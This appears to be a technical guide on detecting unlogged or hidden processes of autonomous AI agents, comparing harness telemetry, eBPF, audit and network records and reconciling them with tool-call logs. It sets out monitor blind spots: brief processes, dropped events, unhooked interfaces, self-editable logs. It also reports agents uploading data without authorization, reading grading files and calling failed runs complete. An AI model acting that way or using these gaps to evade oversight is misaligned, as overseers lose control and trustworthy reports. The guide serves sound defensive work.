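# Detecting hidden or unlogged processes and changes in tool use in autonomous AI agents

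## What an agent's log records and what it can miss

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a web search, file editor or command line, reads the result and chooses again. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness sends it prompts, executes the tool calls in its output and returns the results. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design in Claude Code, Cursor and other common agent products, with a model, a framework that executes tools and a control loop.

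The harness, or a logging library inside it, usually also keeps the log. This log, called the application trace, records prompts and tool calls, and most people read it to find out what an agent did. It is a good record of the model's tool calls, but it shows much less reliably what the computer did as a result.

### One tool call, six processes

Suppose an agent has changed some code and the model now issues a tool call to run the tests. The call has a fixed format, which in an example from OpenTelemetry's *gen ai*, part of an open standard for tracing software, consists of an identifier, a tool name and arguments. A later message carries the response. Here the tool is a shell (a program that accepts typed commands) and the argument is a command that runs the tests with four workers.

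The harness needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to turn that text into a running program, or process. The kernel starts processes and controls their access to files and networks. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. Starting a program on Linux usually takes two system calls. Fork copies the calling process, and exec loads a new program into the copy. The original process is the copy's parent, and every process has a number, its PID. The harness starts a shell this way, the shell starts the test program, and the test program starts four workers to run the tests in parallel.

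| PID | Parent | Program | Entry in the application trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 4100 (the harness) | shell | one: the command and its output |
| 4102 | 4101 | test program | none |
| 4103 to 4106 | 4102 | four workers | none |

The PIDs are invented, but the structure is typical. The agent's process and its descendants form a process tree. This tool call added six processes to the tree but only one entry to the trace, even though the entry is accurate and nobody concealed anything.

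In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted exec calls, which are program starts rather than processes, since one process can load several programs in turn. The median per tool call was 117.2 in MetaGPT, 51.6 in SWE-agent and 3.0 in CAMEL. Hong attributes the gap to how each framework implements its tools. That is probably right for the extremes, but the choice of framework explained only 31% of the variance in the number of subprocesses per run, and 63% remained unexplained by framework or task. So a supervisor can't set one normal number of processes per log entry and flag whatever exceeds it.

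The trace also doesn't record what the processes did. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the system calls and network traffic of an agent that was checking a bibliography for fabricated references. One logged action, a few lines of inline code, connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles, so the single log entry understated the activity. Another logged action ran a script for searching Google Scholar, but the system-level record shows that the script contacted no host because a software dependency was missing. The command alone would have suggested that the search took place, though an error message in the trace showed that it had failed.

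*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) draws a general distinction between what software reported and what the machine observed. A logged shell command is a report, so it doesn't prove that the corresponding process ran.

Log entries for shell commands give the least detail about their effects, which matters because agents do much of their work through the shell. Shell commands are the most common tool in both the Claude and the Codex coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) covers. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the Bash shell took 80.6% of tool execution time in runs on the Haiku model and 98.8% in runs on GLM.

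A supervisor also can't rely on checking just the result. Bühler and colleagues looked at coding and office tasks on which an agent had passed every test all three times. In 18% of these cases the agent had also done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading.

### How activity goes unrecorded

Six kinds of activity commonly leave no entry of their own. All of them have everyday causes.

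- Children of a logged command. The test workers belong here, and so does anything that a script starts. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, give the reason: adding logging code to the agent does not add it to the agent's child processes. Compilers, package installers and test runners all do their work by starting other programs.
- Processes that end within milliseconds. A script may run a quick text search that is over before any monitor looks; the median call to grep, the standard search command, took 2.9 milliseconds in Hong's measurements. Such processes can escape a second record too, if that record consists of periodic snapshots. Wong and Chen started child processes that lived for about 16 milliseconds. Snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and snapshots every 500 milliseconds caught none.
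- Processes that outlive the call. An agent that is testing a web page may start a local server in the background. The shell returns, the harness logs the result, and the server keeps running. Once the server's original parent has exited, Linux assigns it a new one, often the system's service manager, and the line of parents no longer leads back to the agent.
- Jobs that a scheduler runs later. The trace contains the installation of the job and not its execution, which cron, the usual Linux scheduler, starts outside the agent's process tree and perhaps long after the agent has exited. A nightly backup that the user asked for works like this. So does the malicious hourly job that Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, used as a test case, in which the later run opened a connection to an attacker.
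- Actions on another machine. Many agents call tools on remote servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface for such tools. Wong and Chen point out that local monitoring can establish the call and the network connection, but not what the remote server did next. Usually the explanation is simply that another company runs the server.
- Tool calls that do not pass through the logging component. Logging code sits at particular points in the harness, and a developer who connects a new tool by another route gets a working tool and no entries.

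An outside observer will find it hard to tell an action taken through an unlogged path from other faults. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a company's mail gateway has delivered four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The two records are not enough to determine which happened, so Zhao and colleagues leave the question open until another record identifies the sender.

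A log can also record an event but few of its details. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the field for chat history, which includes the arguments of tool calls, is opt-in. An operator might leave it off to keep private data out of the logs, and may then have a list of events without the commands. Current traces also rarely show retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as identifiable phases, according to *Auditable Agents* (2026). Its example is an email sent after a policy check blocked an earlier version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean action from a retry that got around the policy.

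### Unlogged, hidden and unusual

The words "hidden activity" often cover three different situations, and the differences decide what a supervisor should do.

An unlogged process is one that the agent caused but that has no entry in the application trace, for any reason. The four test workers are unlogged, but anyone who lists the machine's processes while they are running will see them under their own names.

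A hidden process is running but missing from the system's list of running processes. This happens only when something, such as an access setting or malicious software, restricts or alters what the list shows. A normal test run produces many unlogged processes but no hidden ones. A process can be both unlogged and hidden, but a supervisor who treats every unlogged process as hidden will wrongly flag ordinary programs such as compilers.

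An unusual tool call can be logged completely. Suppose the agent in the example has edited files and run tests for months, and one day it calls an email tool. The harness logs the recipient, the text and the result, and the entry matches everything that happened on the machine. A comparison with the agent's earlier sessions would reveal the unusual call, which checking the log against the machine would not.

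The unusual call may well be the most serious of the three. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public paste service without authorization to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The upload would have been unacceptable even if it had been fully logged.

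### The trouble with a self-written log

An agent on a user's machine typically runs with that user's privileges. In the simplest setup, the harness does too, and the trace is a file that the user can change. Any program the agent starts can then edit or delete the trace, even by accident, as when a clean-up command matches too many files. Entries can also fail to reach the file, for example if the harness crashes before writing them.

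A common remedy is to make the log tamper-evident, with signatures or a hash chain in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. This helps detect later edits, but Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that it cannot reveal an entry that was never written.

If an agent can leave emails out of its log, the log alone cannot establish that a person approved every email the agent sent. For example, the agent might send emails *a* and *b* with approval and log both. If it also sent *c* without approval and didn't log it, the log would be identical, including the signatures. A check that uses only this log must therefore give the same result in both cases. Either a yes or a no would be wrong in one of them, so the check should report that the log is not enough to decide.

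The proof assumes that whoever writes the log may leave things out, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It does not estimate how often logs are incomplete. It does show the value of a record that would have differed between the two histories and that the agent's side cannot write, such as the log of a mail gateway through which every email must pass.

Zhao and colleagues report a test from a recent preprint, *Hearsay*, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the record that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that record flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. With so few cases, the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish a detection rate for real deployments.

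*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) concludes that an audit built on self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". This is a fair warning to auditors, but the trace is more useful than it suggests. The kernel's events for the six test processes could look identical whether the user or a malicious web page asked for the tests, and only the trace contains the conversation that preceded them. An entry that counts against the agent is also worth taking seriously, even if the agent wrote it. However, a missing entry doesn't show that nothing happened.

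An independent record can show some of what an agent's log misses, but not all of it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that one can test completeness against defined expectations and independent signals, but cannot establish that no unobserved communication took place. If the two records agree, a supervisor can say only that nothing unexplained happened at the points observed.

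For any session, the supervisor needs to check whether anything happened that the log does not explain, and whether the logged behaviour has changed. The first check requires a record that the agent and its harness cannot write, such as kernel events collected through eBPF (a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel), and a method for matching that record to the trace. The second requires a baseline, a description of normal tool use built from earlier sessions. The first check would not flag the email in the example, and the second can miss a forgotten background server if the trace looks like all the earlier ones.

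## Choosing where to observe the agent

A supervisor can record an agent's activity at any layer its commands pass through, from the harness to the point where traffic leaves for other networks. Records taken near the model help explain why something happened, while those taken further away explain less but are usually harder for the agent to alter. Most supervisors will therefore need records from at least two layers.

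| Place | What it records | What it misses | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tool calls, approvals, refusals | Child processes; tools without logging code | Low, plus storage of sensitive text | The harness and anyone who can change its settings |
| Tool gateway | Calls to remote tools, with arguments and results | The local shell; tools reached by another route | Some delay and a service to maintain | The gateway's operator |
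| Periodic process listing | Programs running at that moment | Most short processes; file and network activity | Very low at long intervals | The kernel and the listing program |
| Linux audit system | System calls that match a rule | Calls outside the rules; the reason for a call | High when events are frequent | The kernel and the machine's administrators |
| eBPF programs | Process, file and network events at chosen points | Activity that avoids those points; the reason for it | A few percent in published tests | The kernel, the program that loads them and the administrators |
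| Sandbox or virtual-machine host | Start, stop, disk and network use of the whole machine | Usually the individual processes inside | Depends on the type of isolation | The host's operator |
| Network exit | Destinations, times and volumes | Everything local; encrypted content | A proxy or firewall to maintain | The network's operator |

### Telemetry from the harness

The harness is the easiest place to collect a record, because it already handles every tool call it executes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives this record a standard form. It defines a span, which describes one operation with a start and an end, for each tool execution. The April 2026 version requires only the operation's name in every such span. It recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier, and it leaves out arguments and results unless the operator opts in.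 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a conversation identifier, which lets a supervisor group the records of one session. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that the automatic logging doesn't cover.

The field names in OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old site, now sends readers to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says the conventions there are still in development and warns against assuming they are final. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the documentation of the Claude Code agent still lists the older name. A supervisor should test saved queries after every update, because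 a renamed field can make it look as if a working agent has stopped.

Claude Code exports nothing to its operator by default. Once someone enables the export, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the agent emits one event when a tool finishes and another when a person or rule accepts or rejects a call. The second event is useful because it covers rejected commands, which the kernel can't record because they never run. Unless a further setting is on, the events omit the arguments and give all tools on user-added servers the same name, "mcp_tool". With the setting on, shell commands appear in full, but the separate field for a tool's input cuts off each value after 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000. That is enough for a file path but often too little for an email.

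The other concern is who controls the export. An administrator can lock the destination for all users, and since version 2.1.217 this overrides a destination a developer has set for a single type of record. A developer can still turn off a type of record unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects it. An administrator should lock both settings, because an agent that runs with the developer's privileges may be able to change them too. For Cowork, Anthropic's agent in its desktop app, administrators configure the export centrally, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide for Cowork.

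Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, emits similar events. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) lists an event for each approval decision and one for each tool result, which includes the call's duration and an excerpt of its output. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* also describes metrics on tool calls and approvals. But in April 2026, Codex emitted no telemetry in the mode where another program calls it as a tool. Cline, another coding agent, emits events only when the operator has enabled OpenTelemetry. It's worth running a known command in every product and mode in use to check that the event arrives.

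### A gateway for tool calls

A tool gateway is a service that receives the agent's tool requests, forwards them to the tools and returns the results. It can log each request on a machine where the agent has no account. The mail gateway in the earlier example of the unlogged fourth email worked like this.

The gateway's log is complete only if the tools reject requests from anywhere else. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the gateway, but not the agent, the credentials for the mail server or database. An agent that bypasses the gateway then gets an error from the tool.

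A firewall or a gateway elsewhere on the network may miss an agent's requests to local tools. Ekbote (2026), in *We Empowered AI Agents With 'Hands,' Now We Require Kernel-Level Vision*, points out that under the Model Context Protocol these requests mostly travel through pipes, which are direct connections between two processes on one machine. The shell usually runs on the agent's own machine too. A gateway might therefore record nearly everything important about an agent that answers customer emails but very little about one that writes software.

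### Listing processes at intervals

A supervisor can also ask the operating system for a list of running processes at regular intervals, for example once a second, and save each list. This is easy to set up, but a process that starts and ends between two listings won't appear in either.

Suppose a process starts at a random moment and runs for 50 milliseconds. A supervisor that lists processes once a second will see it only if a listing falls within those 50 milliseconds, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. If 20 such processes start independently, the probability of missing all of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The supervisor has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one, but on average will see only one of the 20.

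Processes that belong to one command rarely start independently, and this greatly affects the chance that a listing catches any of them. If a test program starts all 20 at the same instant, a listing catches all or none, and the chance of catching any is back to 5%. If a script runs them one after another without pauses, they fill a whole second and a listing is certain to catch one. A listing catches one process on average whether the starts are independent, simultaneous or sequential, so a supervisor can't judge the risk from the average alone.

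The formula also somewhat overestimates how many processes snapshots catch. For the 16-millisecond processes that Wong and Chen started, it predicts that snapshots every 20 milliseconds would catch 24 of 30, but the snapshots caught 18. One likely reason is that a listing takes time to produce, so the real interval is longer than planned.

Shortening the interval between process listings helps only up to a point. A supervisor would need at least 20 listings a second to be sure of catching every 50-millisecond process, and about 345 a second to be sure of catching the median grep call in Hong's measurements, which took 2.9 milliseconds. Listings are better suited to finding long-lived processes, such as a forgotten web server.

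### The Linux audit system

Alternatively, the kernel can record every process when it starts, however briefly it runs. Linux has long included an audit system that does this. An administrator gives the kernel rules, such as to record every exec call from a certain user account. A background program called auditd writes the matching records to disk or forwards them. If the agent has its own user account, one rule can select all the programs it starts under that account.

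The overhead depends on the number of events. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research that traced much of it to switching between programs and copying data out of the kernel, and they note that it can limit collection when events are frequent. Recording every file access of a busy agent this way is likely to add a lot of overhead. Recording only program starts adds much less and is a reasonable choice on machines where eBPF is not available.

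### How an eBPF event reaches the collector

eBPF lets a monitor do some of the filtering inside the kernel, before it copies any data out. In the example of the test command, the harness had PID 4100 and the shell had PID 4101. An eBPF monitor would record the shell as follows.

1. A privileged program, the loader, gives the kernel a small eBPF program. The kernel's verifier checks it and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid.
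2. The loader attaches the program to three hooks. These are points in the kernel's code that the kernel reaches when it creates a process, when a process loads a new program and when a process exits. Linux calls them `sched_process_fork`, `sched_process_exec` and `sched_process_exit`.
3. The harness forks. At the first hook the kernel runs the eBPF program, which notes the time, the parent's PID (4100) and the child's PID (4101).
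4. The eBPF program writes this event into a ring buffer, a memory area of fixed size that a collector outside the kernel continually empties. The harness does not have to wait for the collector.
5. The child loads the shell, and the second hook produces an event with the shell's name. When the shell ends, the third hook produces another.
6. The collector reads the events, adds details such as the name of the container, and sends them to a separate machine where the agent has no account.

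The collection does not depend on the agent or the harness, so the four test workers also leave events, as would a process that lived for three milliseconds. The hook for loading a program fires only when the load succeeds, so a supervisor who also wants to record failed attempts has to monitor the system call itself.

Only the last step puts the record out of the agent's reach. An administrator of the machine can normally stop the collector or remove the eBPF program, so Ekbote goes too far in claiming that even a compromised application with root privileges, meaning full administrative rights, cannot manipulate or delete the events. Cui and colleagues are more careful, stating that they trust the kernel, the eBPF system and the loader, and that they assume the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. The agent should run without administrative rights on the monitored machine, and the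 receiving machine should raise an alarm if events stop arriving.

The overhead seems acceptable. Cui and colleagues tested their eBPF monitor, Agent-Warden, on two types of processor, and tasks took 0.2–3.5% longer with it running. But they were testing their own monitor on a limited set of tasks, so an operator should also measure the overhead on real work.

### Falco and Tetragon

Few supervisors need to write their own eBPF programs. Falco, an open-source security monitor, collects system-call events and compares them with rules. Douglas (2025), of the security company Sysdig, explains that the libscap library receives these events from the kernel through either eBPF or a kernel module (code loaded directly into the kernel). Libscap also reads the current state of the operating system, which matters for processes that were already running when Falco started.

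Machines in a cluster often run different kernel versions, so one collection method may not work on all of them. Falco can select a suitable driver (the component that runs in the kernel) for each machine (Douglas, 2024). Because operators can install some drivers separately, libscap checks at start-up whether the driver is compatible, according to the Falco 0.43 documentation. After an upgrade, a supervisor should therefore confirm that every machine is still sending events.

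Tetragon is a similar eBPF tool that can also stop a process. It exports JSON logs, a gRPC stream for other programs and metrics, according to Daniel Vaughan's *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*. Vaughan recommends using it mainly to observe coding agents, because their network destinations and files change with every prompt. A rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses could break an ordinary package installation. He would reserve blocking for a few actions that should never happen, such as loading a kernel module. This seems sensible, at least until the supervisor has seen a few weeks of normal activity.

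However, his example configuration selects file and network events by the path of the Codex program. When Codex starts a shell, the shell runs from a different path, so the filter as written would miss the files that the shell opens. The filter also has to include child processes.

### Counting lost events

Event collection avoids the gaps between listings, but it can lose events when the machine is busy. If events arrive faster than the collector reads them, the fixed-size ring buffer fills up and the eBPF program discards new events. The program adds one to a counter for each discarded event, and the collector reads this counter at regular intervals. The difference between two readings is the number of events lost between them.

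Falco can count dropped events on the kernel side, but an operator has to make sure that the counters are on. An archived manual for Falco 0.30 shows a warning with one dropped system call and a count of 1,181 events. The operator can choose whether Falco ignores a drop, logs it, raises an alert or exits. An alert is usually best for monitoring an agent, because ignoring drops makes an incomplete record look complete and exiting ends the record.

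The monitor can also lose events after they leave the kernel. The monitoring service Datadog lists a separate count for events that Falco drops from its output queue. More events can disappear on the way to the receiving machine. If the collector numbers the events before sending them, a missing number reveals the loss.

A counter of lost events doesn't show which events were lost. A missing event could be an unimportant file read or the creation of a process, and losing the latter can disconnect a whole branch from the agent's process tree. Losses tend to occur when the system is busiest, such as during a large software build, so a low daily average can hide a minute with heavy losses. A supervisor should mark any period with losses as incomplete and not treat a lack of records from it as evidence that nothing happened.

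Larger buffers help, as does a separate buffer for process events, so that a flood of file reads cannot displace them. Filtering more events inside the kernel also helps, but the Falco documentation warns that extra work there can slow down both the kernel and the monitored application. Falco's resource use also varies with the load on the machine, so a test on an idle machine is a poor guide to its resource use during a day of heavy builds.

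### What kernel events leave out

Even a monitor that drops no events records only the activity that passes through its hooks. Some kernel interfaces let programs perform file or network operations without the system calls that monitors usually cover. A program can also map a file into its memory and then read or change the contents without a separate system call for each access, so the record may show nothing after the program opened the file. When an agent works on another host, the local kernel can record only the connection.

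Vaughan suggests an operator could tell a compliance officer that kernel monitoring has confirmed the agent made no connections to unapproved destinations. That claim is justified only if the hooks covered every way of connecting, no events were lost, and the agent did all its work on the monitored machine. A log from the network exit would support the claim better. Storing the list of monitored hooks with the events helps an investigator tell later what a missing event means.

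### The host and the network exit

Many operators run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. If the sandbox is a container, its processes share the host's kernel, so one eBPF collector on the host can cover all its containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the host's operator normally can't see which processes run inside it, but can record when it starts and stops, its disk use and the traffic it sends. To record process events, the supervisor needs either a collector inside the virtual machine or special methods for inspecting its memory from outside. Inspecting memory from outside also helps find hidden processes.

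The host's record is coarse, but an agent that gains full control of the virtual machine still can't change that record without breaking out of the virtual machine.

The network exit is the proxy or firewall through which traffic leaves for other networks. Its log contains destinations, times and volumes, but usually not the process or tool call responsible. Bühler and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent uploaded data to a public paste service. A log at the exit could have shown the destination and the amount of data, regardless of what the agent's own log contained. The exit log would be much less useful if the agent had uploaded the data to a service that it used all day.

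Most traffic is encrypted, so a log kept where traffic leaves the network normally lacks the content. A proxy can decrypt it, but its operator can then read every password and document that passes through. Recording only the destinations is enough for many agents if a firewall blocks any route around the proxy.

### Minimum sets for three deployments

On a Linux laptop, the minimum is the harness's export, with tool arguments switched on, and an eBPF record of process creation, program starts and exits. Both should go to another machine. The agent should have its own user account without administrative rights, because otherwise it may be able to change the collector as easily as its own log. Vaughan notes that eBPF tools for the Mac lag behind those for Linux, and that Apple's Endpoint Security framework offers some similar functions. The agent and collector can instead both run in a Linux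 virtual machine on the Mac. A network proxy is useful but harder to keep in place, because laptops move between networks.

In a container cluster, one eBPF collector on each machine can replace separate collectors for every agent. The minimum also includes the harness's export and a log at the network exit, which is easier to enforce here because the operator controls the network. The agents' containers should have no privileges that would let them change the collector. The minimum also includes alerts for lost events and for collectors that stop reporting, since a cluster has many machines and nobody will notice a stopped collector by chance.

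With a hosted agent, another company controls the machine, so the supervisor can't install anything in its kernel. The supervisor needs at least the provider's export of tool calls, a gateway that holds the credentials for the customer's tools, and the logs of the services on which the agent acts, such as the mail server or code repository. If the provider allows it, the agent's outbound traffic should also go through the customer's proxy. These records can show what the agent did to the customer's systems, but not which processes it ran on the provider's machine. To find that out, the supervisor has to either get kernel-level records from the provider and trust them, or move the agent to a machine the supervisor controls.

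## Matching processes to logged tool calls

Once the application trace and the kernel's events are on a machine that the agent can't change, a supervisor can compare them. This comparison, called reconciliation, links processes to the tool calls that caused them and lists any processes or calls left unmatched. An ordinary program can do most of this without an AI model.

The trace has to include an identifier, start and end times, arguments and a result for each call. OpenClaw, an open-source agent for personal use, records most of these. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's session files, which link each call to its result through a shared identifier. For shell commands, the files may also contain the duration and the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends (zero normally means success). Separate log files mark the start and end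 of each tool execution.

The independent record must include each process's PID, parent, program, arguments, start time and end time. Exit codes, working directories, changed files and network destinations also help. AgentSight, an open-source monitor from Zheng and colleagues, collects all of these.

### Building the process tree

The tree begins with the harness, whose PID the supervisor can record at launch. A fork event adds a child under its parent, an exec event updates the program listed in an existing entry, and an exit event adds an end time. The supervisor should keep the entries of finished processes, because a child may outlive its parent and would otherwise lose its link to the tree.

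If the agent is already running, it's best to attach the kernel hooks before listing its current processes. In the opposite order, a process that starts between the two steps will be missing from both.

One PID can belong to several programs in turn. A shell that receives a single command often loads the new program in its own place, without a fork, so the same process is first a shell and then a test program. Cui and colleagues record a link from the old program to the new one. Linux also reports new threads, which are parallel strands of execution within one process, at the same hook as new processes. Cui and colleagues resolve each thread to its process so that a program with 30 threads does not look like 30 programs.

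### Ancestry, time and arguments

The supervisor should check ancestry first, because the kernel records it directly. In the test run example, a worker with PID 4103 descends from the shell, 4101, whose parent is the harness, 4100. But every process started by a local tool call descends from the harness, so ancestry doesn't show which call started the shell.

The supervisor therefore needs to use time and arguments to match only the harness's direct children. Every process descended from a matched shell belongs to the same call, so one match accounts for all six processes in the test run.

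To match by time, let *a* and *b* be the logged start and end of a call, and let ε be an allowance for clock error, such as 50 milliseconds. A direct child process that started at time *s* could belong to the call if *a* − ε ≤ *s* ≤ *b* + ε. If no call meets this condition, the process is unexplained.

The supervisor should compare arguments even if only one logged call fits a process's start time. Suppose a test run takes eight seconds, and three seconds in, the harness starts another shell without logging it. If the supervisor matched by time alone, it would attribute the extra shell to the test run, but the shell's arguments would show that it ran a different command.

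Some harnesses keep one shell open and send each command to it. That shell is then the direct child of the harness for every command, so the supervisor has to apply the time and argument checks one level lower, to the programs that the shell starts.

Comparing arguments as plain text produces many false mismatches. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether commands change between the model and the program that runs them. Human annotators judged 35 pairs of commands to have the same effect, but a text comparison classified 15 of those pairs as different. For instance, quotation marks around a simple file name change the text of a command but not the file it opens.

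The supervisor can solve this by using the shell's own parser to split both commands into programs, arguments and operators, then comparing the parts. The results matched the annotators' judgments on all 115 pairs in the sample, and the method produced a result for 99.98% of 32,259 Bash calls from real work sessions. Some harnesses add set-up text around each command, which the supervisor has to remove before comparing.

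Sometimes a command really does change before it runs. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows altered 902 of 7,491 commands (12.0%) that contained code, escape sequences or long text. No other commands changed, so this was about 2.8% of all the Bash calls. On Linux, commands that a harness passed to Bash as an argument arrived intact, including all 161,214 in a separate set of Codex calls. The harnesses OpenHands and SWE-ReX did alter some commands on Linux, because they edit the text before Bash receives it.

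So a difference that remains after parsing is more suspicious on Linux than on Windows, at least for harnesses that pass commands on directly. On Windows, the harness is a likely cause, but the supervisor should still check what the altered command did, because it may have changed the wrong file. Of 663 calls in which the Windows tool had merged pairs of backslashes, 535 ran without a reported error.

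If the operator has left arguments out of the log, the supervisor can match a call to a process only by ancestry and time, and should mark the match as weaker.

### Sorting the results

After matching, each process belongs in one of three groups. A process is explained if it is a direct child of the harness and matches a logged call by time and arguments. It is an expected child if it descends from an explained process and does what the logged command normally does. Any other process is unexplained.

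The difficult part is deciding what a command normally does. If the supervisor accepts every descendant process of a logged command, it won't flag a script, whichever server the script contacts. Accepting only the programs named in the command would mean reviewing every compiler. A workable compromise is to keep a short list for each common command of the programs it may start, the destinations they may contact and how long they may run. Records of earlier sessions can supply a first draft of these lists.

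This invented example applies these rules to the test run. The harness logs call A, which runs the tests with four workers and ends successfully after 8.30 seconds. It then logs call B, which saves a summary to `report.txt`. Times are in seconds from the start of call A.

| Time | Event | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4101, a shell, starts under the harness | Time and arguments match call A | Explained |
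| 0.05 | 4102, the test program, starts under 4101 | Ancestry; the command names it | Expected child |
| 0.40 | 4103 to 4106, four workers, start under 4102 | Ancestry; the command asks for four | Expected children |
| 2.10 | 4107, a download program, starts under 4104 | Ancestry leads to call A, but the list for test runs doesn't include it | Unexplained |
| 2.15 | 4107 connects to an outside server | The list for test runs allows only local connections | Unexplained |
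| 5.00 | 4108, a web server, starts under 4102 | Ancestry; the list includes it | Expected child |
| 8.25 | 4102 to 4106 exit | They end before the call does | No further question |
| 8.30 | 4101 exits with code 0 | Time and exit code agree with the log | Explained |
| 9.00 | The trace contains call B, with the result "success" | The independent record has no write to `report.txt` | Logged call without effect |
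| 38.30 | 4108 is still running | The list allows 10 seconds after the call ends | Unexplained |

The rules account for six of the eight processes. A person still has to examine the download program, the web server and the missing report.

The download program's parent is one of the workers, so the supervisor knows where it came from but not why a test needed it. The program's arguments and the code of that worker's test may show that it fetched a sample file, which would be harmless and could go on the list. For the web server, the person should find out whether the tests failed to stop it and whether other machines can reach it. Some build tools deliberately leave a process running to make the next build faster, so the time limit should depend on the tool.

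### Logged calls with no effect

The supervisor notices the missing report only if it also checks in the other direction, from the log to the independent record. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, compactly defines a two-way check. His evaluation is weak evidence because it gives a perfect score to software he develops himself, but the definition works with any pair of records.

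Let *D* be the collection of changes that the agent made, each described by its type and target, such as (write, `report.txt`). Let *S* be the matching collection for tool calls logged as successful. Both are multisets, so repeated items count separately. If the agent sent three emails to one address but logged only two, one email in *D* has no match in *S*.

- If *D* contains something that *S* lacks, a change has no successful log entry.
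- If *S* contains something that *D* lacks, a logged success has no matching change.
- If both have something left over, the agent may have acted on the wrong target.

In the example, (write, `report.txt`) is in *S* but not in *D*. If *D* also had a leftover (write, `reports.txt`), the agent probably used the wrong file name. The two entries could also come from separate faults, so a person should check both.

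*S* excludes log entries that report failure. A call that failed halfway may still have changed something, and this change then appears to have no log entry. The supervisor should check the failed calls before classifying such a change as unlogged.

Metere's check ignores order, timing and content, so two errors can cancel out. If an agent sends an unlogged email to an address and logs a different email to the same address that it never sent, *D* and *S* are equal. Adding a fingerprint of the message to each item would reveal the difference. As Metere acknowledges, the check also misses leaks that only read data, because they change nothing. Kernel events for opened files and network connections can help detect these leaks.

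The supervisor has to decide which effect to expect from each tool. A shell command should start a process, but a file editor built into the harness usually doesn't. For call B, the supervisor would look for a write by the harness itself. A remote tool's only local effect may be a network connection. A refused command should have no local effect.

The right program can start without doing the intended work. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the Qwen Code agent on Windows, 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program because the Windows command interpreter stopped at the first line break. A process check would find the program named in the log and classify it as explained. Only the missing files or connections would show that it had done nothing. The agent's final message is a poor substitute for checking those effects. On tasks that Yang and colleagues designed to trigger such changes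 to commands, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

### Why harmless activity fails to match

Clock differences are a common cause of failed matches, and the likely one if every call is off by the same amount. A harness normally logs the time of day, while eBPF programs often count nanoseconds since the machine started, using a counter that stops while a laptop sleeps. If the supervisor calculates the difference between the clocks only once, every match after the first sleep may fail, so the collector should read both clocks together at regular intervals. If the two records come from different machines, the supervisor can also run a harmless command at the start of each session and compare its two timestamps.

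Linux also reuses PIDs. On a machine with a limit of 32,768, a build that starts 100 processes a second goes through all the numbers in about five and a half minutes. A new process can then receive the PID of an old test worker, and a program that matches on PID alone will assign it to the old tool call. Identifying each process by both its PID and its start time prevents this.

Cui and colleagues built two versions of their monitor. One keeps a table indexed by PID and must delete each entry when the process ends. The other attaches its data to the kernel's own record of the process, which the kernel removes automatically. The second design avoids outdated entries but needs a kernel that supports it. Containers can number their processes separately, so the harness may report PID 12 for a process whose PID on the host is 4101. The collector should therefore store both numbers.

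Background helpers start without any tool call. Anthropic lists several that Claude Code starts as subprocesses, including local tool servers, language servers (programs that analyse code) and commands that users set to run at certain points. The supervisor can keep a list of approved helpers with their paths, arguments and usual destinations.

However, the supervisor should still check what listed helpers do. A local tool server carries out tool calls, and any process it starts is its own child, not a direct child of the harness. The supervisor therefore has to match these processes to calls by time and arguments, as it does for a shell that stays open. If a helper starts a process while no call is under way, that process needs an explanation.

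Package managers, which install software and its dependencies, produce a lot of expected activity. A single command to install a library may download dozens of others, run their installation scripts and start a compiler. Approving all of this in advance would be risky, because an installation script can run almost any program. A better rule would allow downloads from package registries the operator has approved and writes to the project's own folders. If an installation script read a password file, that read would still be unexplained, even though the script descends from a logged command.

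Parallel tool calls are hard to tell apart by time. If an agent starts two shells within a few milliseconds, both are children of the harness and either could belong to either call. Their arguments usually show which shell belongs to which call. If the commands are identical, the supervisor can match the two shells to the two calls as a group, since swapping them would rarely change the result, and a third identical shell would still be noticeable because it would have no matching call.

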